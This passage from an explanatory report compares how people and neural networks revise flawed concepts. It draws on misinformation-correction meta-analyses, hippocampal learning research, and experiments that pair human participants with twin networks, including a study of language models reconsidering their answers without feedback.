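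Estimates of the size of this effect vary widely. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 people and found a remaining influence of r = −0.05, or about 0.1 standard deviations. An earlier meta-analysis, *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017), found 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. The two analyses selected different experiments, so neither figure should be taken as the general size of the effect. Both found that corrections left some influence behind. Walter and Tukachinsky found more remaining influence when people had met the misinformation repeatedly or when the correction came after a delay, and both conditions usually apply to a naive idea about heat.

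Corrections of misinformation about science have had uncertain results. Chan and Albarracín (2023) combined 205 effects from studies with 60,861 people and found an average improvement of 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.43. The average benefit could therefore be zero, or about as large as that of refutation texts. Many of these studies dealt with disputed public issues, and corrections worked better when they were detailed and the issue was not politically polarised. The research on refutation texts is therefore probably the better guide to concepts that are not politically disputed, such as the temperature of spoons.

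### Fast and slow learning in the brain

*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) proposed how people learn new things quickly without losing old knowledge. The explanation starts from catastrophic interference in neural networks. To avoid this interference, a system that stores general knowledge in shared connections has to change those connections slowly. But people can remember a single event for years.

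They proposed that the brain solves this problem with two learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, gives each experience a pattern of activity that overlaps little with the others, so it can store an event after one exposure. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses overlapping patterns and changes its connections slightly each time, which lets it learn what many experiences have in common. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus reactivates recent memories, and the cortex gradually learns from them along with other experiences. Replay in artificial networks serves the same purpose.

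This theory may explain why flawed concepts survive instruction. A student can remember this afternoon's demonstration with the two spoons because the hippocampus stored it at once, but the cortex still reflects years of touching cold taps, cold railings and warm blankets. The demonstration comes to mind easily in class, but a month later, or under time pressure, the older knowledge may determine the answer. The 1995 theory was not about science lessons, and applying it to them remains a hypothesis, but it would explain both why a tutorial works quickly and why some hesitation remains.

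Researchers disagree about how far memories become independent of the hippocampus. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, a 2026 review, describes two theories. In the standard model, the cortex eventually takes over, which fits the finding that patients with hippocampal damage lose recent memories more than old ones. In multiple trace theory, detailed memories of events always need the hippocampus, and only general knowledge can survive without it. The dispute matters less for concepts, because both theories allow the cortex to keep general knowledge. The roles of the hippocampus and cortex also overlap. *A neural network model of hippocampal contributions to category learning* reports growing evidence that the hippocampus picks up regularities across experiences as well, and so helps people learn categories.

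The cortex can sometimes learn quickly. Tse, Langston and colleagues (2007), in *Schemas and Memory Consolidation*, trained rats for several weeks to find six flavours of food, each in its own place in an arena. The rats could then learn the places of two new flavours in a single trial. When the researchers damaged the hippocampus 48 hours later, the rats still remembered the new places. Neural networks likewise learn the familiar part of a new item quickly.

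A correction to a flawed concept has the opposite problem, because it conflicts with existing knowledge. Teachers may be able to reduce the conflict by linking the correction to something the student already understands correctly. Most students know that a metal pan handle burns the hand sooner than a wooden one. Conduction explains both this and why a metal spoon feels cold, since metal quickly carries heat into the hand or away from it. The student can then accept that the spoon felt cold and give up only the idea that metal is cold.

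### How the brain updates a memory

Experiments from 2026 show in more detail what happens in the hippocampus when an expectation fails. Most of them concern memories of objects and places, so they are only indirect evidence about concepts.

The brain's response depends on what was wrong. Infobae's *Cómo el cerebro adapta la memoria ante situaciones inesperadas* (2026) describes a study in which 28 volunteers memorised sequences of five pictures in particular positions and then saw altered versions in a scanner. Activity increased towards the front of the hippocampus when a picture changed and towards the back when a position changed. When both changed, the response lay in between. A neural network's training error, by contrast, doesn't identify which part of a concept was wrong. If the brain uses this extra information to revise a memory, it could more easily leave the correct parts alone,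 but the scans show only that the responses differ.

After a mismatch, the brain can either change the old memory or form a new one alongside it. Preston Lab's *Our new paper isolates moments of new memory creation from memory updating* (2026) summarises an experiment that used a computational model to predict which one a learner was doing on each trial. Activity in the front part of the hippocampus differed between the two, whether or not the learner answered correctly. People who showed a clearer difference early on were more likely to master the task. If a science lesson leads a student to form a new memory without changing the old one, both ideas will remain, as the research on coexistence suggests.

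The brain then needs a way to choose between competing memories. Neuroscience News' *Brain Switch for Recent Memory Retrieval Identified* describes work at KAIST, a South Korean university, on a pathway from the septum to the entorhinal cortex, the main gateway to the hippocampus. The pathway biases recall towards recent memories of events over older ones. If such a mechanism failed, a person could recall an outdated memory even though the newer one was still stored. It is unknown whether anything similar selects between a naive and a scientific concept.

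Flexibility also has a drawback. In *Inhibitory tone in the dentate gyrus dynamically prioritizes memory flexibility or stability*, Pérez-Montoyo, Caramés and colleagues (2026) changed the activity of inhibitory cells in part of the hippocampus while mice learned where two objects stood. A day later, they moved one object and measured whether the mice explored it more. The mice normally failed to notice a shift of 10 centimetres, but noticed it if inhibition had been low during learning. If inhibition had been high, they missed a shift of 15 centimetres but noticed one of 20. Changing the inhibition after learning or during the test had no such effect.

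Low inhibition was a disadvantage when there was more to remember. In a second task, with only seven mice in each group, the mice had to learn the positions of objects in four different arenas. Those with low inhibition did worse than untreated mice, and those with high inhibition came in between. A computer model had predicted that low inhibition would make memories easier to disturb. Pérez-Montoyo and colleagues suggest that the brain adjusts inhibition to the situation, which would let it favour flexibility at one moment and stability at another. However, they set the level with a drug and did not observe the brain adjusting it.

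Having two learning systems doesn't fully protect animals from interference either. In *Contamination of Engram Coactivity Networks During Forgetting*, another 2026 study, mice learned the positions of two objects and half an hour later explored an unfamiliar chamber full of other things. If they spent 30 minutes in the chamber, they didn't notice the next day that one of the original objects had moved. Spending only ten minutes there, or exploring the chamber before learning, didn't measurably impair their memory of the positions.

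## What happens when people and networks face the same test?

According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a model that learns something new loses its old knowledge suddenly and completely, whereas people forget gradually and often usefully. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* reports a growing sense that learning over time is one of the areas where people are furthest ahead of AI. But much of the evidence comes from giving people and networks different tests. A network in the laboratory learns one set of sums right after another, while a student learns over years, sleeps between lessons and has a teacher who says when the topic changes. When several recent experiments gave people and networks the same examples in the same order, the two behaved more alike than those accounts suggest.

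### A rule for summer and winter

In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) asked 305 people to learn where six imaginary plants grow on a planet. For each plant, people set a dial to its summer position on a circle and saw the right answer, then did the same for winter. The winter position was always the same angle away from the summer one, such as 120° clockwise, so anyone who noticed this rule could work out the winter position from the summer one.

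After ten rounds, six new plants replaced the old ones without any announcement. Ten rounds later the original plants came back. This time people saw the right answers only for summer, so their winter answers showed which rule they were using. The groups differed in the rule for the new plants:

| Group | People | Rule for the new plants |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 103 | Unchanged |
| Near | 101 | Shifted by 30° |
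| Far | 101 | Shifted by 180° |

Each person had a "twin", a small linear network with two layers of weights that trained on the same plants in the same order.

Holton and colleagues scored each answer as 1 minus the error divided by 180°. A learner who applies the old rule to a new plant is off by 30° in the Near group, which scores 0.83, and by 180° in the Far group, which scores 0. The networks performed much like such a learner. When the new plants appeared, their winter accuracy fell by 0.13 to 0.14 more in the Near group than in the Same group, and by 0.94 more in the Far group. The groups were in the same order for people, but the differences were smaller. Accuracy in the Far group fell by about 0.24 more than in the Same group and about 0.18 more than in the Near group. A new rule similar to the old one therefore helped both people and networks with the new plants.

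It also interfered more with the old rule. When tested again on the original plants, the Near networks applied the new rule, while the Far networks went back to the old one. Among people who had learned the new rule, the probability of using it on the original plants was about 0.2 higher in the Near group than in the Far group.

This happened because of how the networks' hidden layers represented the plants. In the Near networks, the activations for both sets of plants lay in the same plane. The first layer of weights gives each plant a point in this plane, and the second layer turns that point into a summer and a winter position. All the plants share the second layer, so when a Near network shifts the rule by 30° for the new plants, it also shifts the rule for the old ones. The Far networks placed the new plants in a plane at right angles to the first, so they could learn the new rule without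 changing the old one. This took longer because the error hardly fell at first, as at the start of training.

A short calculation shows why 180° has this effect. The network gives each position as two coordinates, so every plant has a list of four target numbers. If two plants share a summer position but their rules differ by an angle δ, the similarity of their lists (the cosine of the angle between them) is

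(1 + cos δ) / 2

This is 1 for the same rule, 0.93 for a shift of 30° and 0 for a shift of 180°. For the network, the Far rule is unrelated to the old one, though a person might describe it as the opposite. A shift of 90° would give 0.5, but the experiment doesn't show how people or networks would respond to it.

### Lumpers and splitters

The Near group's average combines two different responses. Of the 80 people in the group who had learned the new rule, 38 mostly applied it to the original plants as well, and 42 went back to the old rule. Holton and colleagues call the 38 "lumpers" and the 42 "splitters", terms Charles Darwin used for naturalists who preferred few species and those who preferred many.

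The researchers could produce a similar split in networks by changing the size of the initial weights. With small initial weights, training builds a hidden layer that reflects the structure of the task, which is called "rich" learning. With large ones, the network keeps most of its random starting patterns and mainly learns how to combine them into an output, which is called "lazy" learning.

| | Splitters | Lumpers | Lazy networks | Rich networks |
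|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy when the new plants appeared | −0.21 | −0.06 | −0.43 | −0.17 |
| Winter accuracy for a plant whose winter position they never saw | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Summer accuracy, which requires memorising each plant | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Remembered in which half of the study a plant first appeared | 90.2% | 75.5% | – | – |

Lumpers were better wherever the rule helped, and splitters were better at remembering individual plants. The lumpers' mistakes therefore don't come from a lack of effort. Splitters seem to have protected the old rule partly by relying less on rules. Lazy networks matched the splitters better than networks with replay, protected weights or separate modules did.

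The match has been shown only in behaviour, since nobody recorded brain activity, and nothing in the brain clearly corresponds to the size of a network's initial weights. It is also unknown whether a lumper in this task would be one in another.

The more important limitation for a report on flawed concepts is that the old rule stayed valid for its own plants, so the experiment tests interference more directly than correction. Some lumpers may have been revising sensibly. Nobody had told them that each set of plants had its own rule, so they could have concluded that the planet's seasons had changed and applied the new angle to every plant.

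### Learning the exceptions to a rule

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, came closer to testing how learners correct a concept that is too broad. People learned to sort eight pictures of bugs into good and bad. The bugs differed in wings, body pattern and antennae, with two versions of each. Sorting by one feature, such as the wings, was right for six bugs and wrong for the other two, much as "birds fly" is right for robins but wrong for penguins.

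The 207 participants each had 240 practice trials with feedback, followed by a test without it. All of them saw each bug equally often, but in one of three orders. A twin network with 32 hidden units trained on each person's exact sequence. From the answers, Rubruck and colleagues worked out which strategy each learner was following at the test:

| Order of practice | People who knew the rule and exceptions | People who used only the rule | Networks that knew the rule and exceptions | Networks that used only the rule |
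|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exceptions at first, then more and more | 65.3% | 22.2% | 51.4% | 19.4% |
| The same mixture throughout | 44.4% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Many exceptions at first, none at the end | 19.4% | 56.9% | 29.2% | 58.3% |

The rest answered at random or followed some other strategy. With the constant mixture, people got only 44 percent of the exceptions right in the first block, which is worse than guessing, because they were applying the rule to them. The networks also went through a phase of applying the rule to the exceptions.

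Starting with the rule alone makes this mistake stronger at first. By the second block, 87.5 percent of people in that group were following only the rule, but by the fifth, 70.8 percent had learned the exceptions too. The group also did better than the constant-mixture group on the ordinary bugs, so correcting the concept had not damaged the part that was right. The networks gained 7.1 percentage points on the exceptions but lost 2.4 on the ordinary bugs. When Rubruck and colleagues added a final block with the usual mixture, the loss disappeared and a gain of 4 points on the exceptions remained. They did not run this control with people. Because people's last block contained twice as many exceptions as the constant-mixture group's, recent practice may explain some of the human advantage.

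Their explanation is that a network which has found one useful feature compresses its hidden layer, nearly erasing differences in the other features. To learn the exceptions, it has to bring these differences back. If this is right, the order of practice should matter most for learners who start with a strongly compressed representation.

To test this, Rubruck and colleagues first trained 1,027 new participants and their twin networks on a different set of bugs. Half learned a rule based on one feature, and the other half learned a rule that required combining two. The researchers measured compression in the networks with the participation ratio, which is 1 if the activations vary along a single line and 3 if they vary equally in three directions. The ratio was 1.09 after the one-feature rule and 2.93 after the two-feature rule. All the learners then did the task with exceptions.

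Starting without exceptions raised the share of people who had learned both the rule and the exceptions by the last block. The share rose from 41.7 to 78.8 percent among people who had trained on one feature, and from 51.4 to 73.4 percent among those who had trained on two. In the networks, starting without exceptions improved accuracy on the exceptions by 5.1 points after one-feature training and 1.8 points after two-feature training. When the researchers froze the hidden layer so that it couldn't compress anything, the earlier training no longer affected this gain.

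This second experiment is more convincing. In the first, Rubruck and colleagues chose the networks' learning rate and noise to match people's average accuracy, so some of the resemblance was built in. In the second, they kept those settings and adjusted only how often the networks answered at random. The evidence for compression in people is still indirect, because it relies on reaction times to show which features a person is attending to.

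The people who learned the exceptions corrected the wrong cases and kept the right ones, as a successful revision should. The experiment can't show whether such a correction carries over to further conclusions, because practice had covered all eight bugs, or whether it lasts, because the test followed immediately.

### Sudden changes of strategy

Learners can find it very hard to notice a feature again once they have dismissed it. Rubruck and colleagues cite experiments, including one by Löwe and colleagues, in which people learned that colour was irrelevant to a visual task. These people could then complete hundreds of trials without realising that colour now fully predicted the right answer. *Regularised neural networks mimic human insight* (Löwe and colleagues, 2023) compares the behaviour of networks with the sudden change of strategy that can follow in people. Regularisation is any pressure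 towards simpler solutions during training, such as weight decay.

Gradual training can produce a sudden change because a suppressed feature generates almost no activation, and therefore only weak gradients. In the equation for deep linear networks, if full use of colour is 1 and the network starts from 0.001, it takes 2.4 units of time to reach 10 percent and another 2.2 to reach 90 percent. If earlier training has pushed colour down to 0.00001, reaching 10 percent takes 4.7 units, but going from there to 90 percent still takes 2.2. Stronger suppression therefore delays the change but doesn't slow it once it begins. People's insights might arise in the same way, but thinking of a new hypothesis would also be expected to change someone's behaviour suddenly.

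### When blocks of practice help and when they hurt

In an earlier study, *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018) taught people and networks to sort items into categories in more than one task. People learned better when they practised one task at a time, in blocks, but networks forgot earlier tasks when trained that way and learned better when the tasks were mixed.

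Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning in Humans and Neural Networks*, found that practising in blocks can hurt learning in both people and networks. They showed 200 people clouds of moving dots that were mostly yellow or blue and drifted up or down. One key was correct for "yellow and up" and "blue and down", and another for the other two combinations. People practised for 100 trials in one of four orders, then took a test of 16 hard trials. Small simulated networks with four hidden units learned an equivalent task, with 10,000 networks for each order.

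| Order of practice | People above 65% accuracy in the test | Networks above 65% accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gradually harder | 60% | 11.5% |
| Random difficulty | 40% | 1.1% |
| Always hard | 30% | 0% |
| In blocks | 16% | 0% |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but the levels aren't comparable, partly because the networks could also give no answer. The human figure for blocks is even worse than it looks, because passing 65 percent takes 11 right answers out of 16, and someone who guessed every time would manage that in about 10 percent of attempts.

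The blocked order began mostly with one half of the combinations, such as the yellow clouds, and gradually moved to the other half. While nearly all the clouds are yellow, direction alone gives the right key, so a learner can do well without noticing that colour matters. When the blue clouds take over, the link between direction and key reverses. A learner who then keeps only the newer link gets every blue cloud right and every yellow one wrong, which is 50 percent in a balanced test. The blocked networks seem to have done this. At the end of practice, 99.97 percent of them were above the threshold, but none were in the test. They didn't recover even after a very long period of further training on hard examples, though the networks that had trained at random or constantly high difficulty did. Strittmatter and colleagues didn't give people extra training, so nobody knows whether they would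 have recovered.

Strittmatter and colleagues attribute the conflict with Flesch's result to a difference between the tasks. Flesch's participants learned separate tasks, and practising each in its own block helps to keep them distinct. The dots formed a single task whose rule combines two features, and practising in blocks hides the need to combine them.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Someone who treated yellow and blue as two separate tasks with opposite rules would have answered every trial correctly, so in principle blocks could have helped here too. People may have failed to see a boundary because the mixture changed gradually, or because the experiment lasted only about five minutes. To separate these possibilities, an experiment would have to use the same dots and change only how clearly one block ends and the next begins.

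In the bug experiment, people benefited from practising the rule before its exceptions, which also seems to conflict with this result. But ordinary bugs still made up half of the last block in that order, so the learners kept practising the old cases while they learned the new ones, as a network does with replay. The blocked dot training gradually phased out the old cases.

### Do people forget temporarily?

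*Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) also found that networks show a stability gap when new training begins, even if they replay all of their old data. If people had such a gap, a student who knows French and starts learning Spanish would at first get worse at French, despite regular refresher lessons, and then recover.

Researchers at the University of Groningen and KU Leuven address this question in a 2026 *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* article. According to Rijksuniversiteit Groningen's *Vergeetachtig neuraal netwerk laat zien hoe mensen leren* (2026), they hope that this form of forgetting in networks will help explain how the brain learns. In a March 2026 lecture, *Forgetting in Brains and Machines*, van de Ven treats it as an open question and outlines an experiment. People would learn one task and then practise it together with a new one. Researchers would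 test them on the old task before the new one starts, shortly after it starts, and at the end. A stability gap would appear as a weak result on the second test and strong results on the other two.

Most studies of learning lack the middle test. Holton and colleagues tested the old rule only after people had finished learning the new one, and the old plants didn't appear in between, so any loss they found could be ordinary interference. The bug experiment has the right conditions for a stability gap, because people kept practising the ordinary bugs as the exceptions began to appear. Their accuracy on the ordinary bugs fell somewhat during this period, as did the networks', but the ordinary bugs also became less frequent, which could explain the drop without a stability gap.

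People are also harder to test than networks. A researcher can copy a network's weights after every training step and test the copy, which leaves the original unchanged. A person who takes a French test gets some practice in French, so frequent tests could close the gap they are meant to find.

### Reconsidering an answer

People and networks both received feedback in the studies described so far. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) compared people and language models that had to improve their answers without feedback. Both answered a question, then saw it again with an earlier answer, which they could keep or change.

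The comparison used three tasks. In the mathematics task, each of 709 questions came with a chosen answer, sometimes a wrong one, and people and models had to pick which of four lines of reasoning led to it. In the film task, they read 908 reviews and estimated the rating from 1 to 10 that went with each. The third task had 250 questions about the order of events. The table shows results before and after reconsidering, with errors in the film ratings measured as the average squared difference, so that lower is better:

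| | Mathematics | Error in film ratings | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 83.0% → 88.0% | 2.43 → 2.00 | 38.2% → 40.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% → 81.5% | 1.59 → 2.06 | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 1.79 → 1.94 | 53.6% → 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% → 78.7% | 1.76 → 2.02 | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion weights) | 77.6% → 77.5% | 2.01 → 2.24 | 49.2% → 48.4% |
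| Mistral Large | 75.0% → 74.3% | 1.76 → 1.86 | 45.6% → 46.4% |

People improved on all three tasks. The models hardly changed on two of them and got worse at the film ratings. Two newer models also did slightly worse in mathematics, with GPT-5-mini falling from 96.8 to 96.4 percent and GPT-5.2 from 84.2 to 83.1 percent.

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so Tao and colleagues also compared reconsidering with answering again from scratch, ten times for each model. In mathematics, four of the five original models did about equally well either way, and Claude did slightly worse when it reconsidered. On questions about the order of events, Claude did 1.8 points better when it reconsidered. This gain is statistically clear, although Tao and colleagues report that no model had one.

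Revising an answer involves detecting that it is wrong and finding a better one. Tao and colleagues measured these abilities separately. In mathematics, the models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to detect their errors. With the film ratings, they changed wrong answers only about 0.9 to 1.6 times as often as right ones.

To test correction on its own, the researchers told the models whether each mathematics answer was right, without revealing the correct answer. A model that ruled out its old answer and guessed among the other three would be right 33.3 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3 percent of its wrong answers, Claude 37.2 percent, and GPT-4o 33.4 percent, which is about the same as guessing. Mistral and Llama corrected only about 17 percent. Telling the weaker models that an answer was wrong therefore did little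 to help them find a better one. They benefited mainly from learning which answers to keep, since all the models kept at least 97 percent of the answers they were told were right.

Tao and colleagues also had people revise the models' answers, and had the models revise people's answers and one another's. This tests whether the models did badly only because they started from poor answers. People improved the answers or at least did no net harm in nearly every combination, even with film ratings that were better than their own first attempts. Models generally made one another's film ratings worse. They improved many of the people's ratings, but these were less accurate to begin with, so moving them towards a model's usual answer would have been enough to improve them. In mathematics, only DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the five models, improved answers from most sources.

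The paper's explanation is that a model given only its own answer gets no new information, so it can't become less uncertain about the right one. This doesn't explain the difference between people and models, because the people who reconsidered their own answers got no new information either, and they improved. A second look can help without new facts if the first one missed something in the question. The difference must have more to do with how people and models use the second attempt.

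Some of the difference may also come from the experiment's design. Tao and colleagues compared the models' second answers with fresh attempts but report no such control for people, who might have improved just as much by doing the task again. About 10 to 15 people worked on each set of questions, so each had plenty of practice by the end, whereas a model starts each question from scratch. The instructions asked whether the reader agreed or disagreed with "another annotator", which may have encouraged changes. When the researchers instead told the models to revise a film rating only if they found a specific error, the models changed far fewer ratings, and the harm shrank but didn't disappear.

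These are also single answers rather than concepts. The study is most useful for understanding revision because it separates detecting an error from correcting it. Training with gradient descent supplies both the information that a network's answer is wrong and the right answer, whereas a person or model revising a concept alone has to work out both.

### Context and weights as fast and slow learning

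A language model can use a correction as soon as the correction appears in its context, while training changes the model's weights slowly. This suggests a parallel with people, in whom the hippocampus learns quickly, like in-context learning, and the cortex learns slowly, like training.

Several findings fit this idea. A model that goes back to its old answer in the next conversation resembles the student who follows the spoon demonstration in class but calls metal cold a month later. The networks in the bug experiment have only slow learning. Starting without exceptions made them slightly worse at the test's ordinary bugs than training on the constant mixture did, whereas it made people better. This is weak support, because the networks' disadvantage disappeared after a final block of the usual mixture. Rubruck and colleagues suggest that a model with a separate hippocampus might do better,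 since brain scans show that exceptions activate the hippocampus. Holton and colleagues point out that their networks can't first learn a task quickly and then integrate it into older knowledge.

The parallel between people and networks is weakest at this integration step, which in the brain depends partly on replay. Van de Ven describes recordings from mice in which patterns of hippocampal activity were more likely to return later if they had replayed more strongly, and less likely to return if replay was disrupted. An ordinary language model has no such process for storing in its weights what it picks up in a conversation.

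The hippocampus and a model's context also seem to store things differently. The hippocampus stores similar experiences separately, but in Park and Choi's experiment, examples of multiples of 4 in the context also changed the models' answers about other even numbers. Corrections in the context spread to the same neighbours as corrections to the weights, which would be unexpected if only the weights behaved like the cortex.

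It is also unclear how separate the two systems are in people. *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules* (Hewson, Sloman and Dubova, 2024) proposes that a single system learns both individual episodes and general rules. It notes that cognitive scientists often treat these as competing processes that need separate systems. The experiments with plants, bugs and dots give the single-system idea some support, because small networks with one kind of learning reproduced much of what people did. But each experiment lasted about half an hour or less, and Holton and colleagues point out that replay and the strengthening of connections in the brain may need longer. A second system could therefore matter a great deal for a concept that someone revises over weeks, even if its effects hardly show in a single session.
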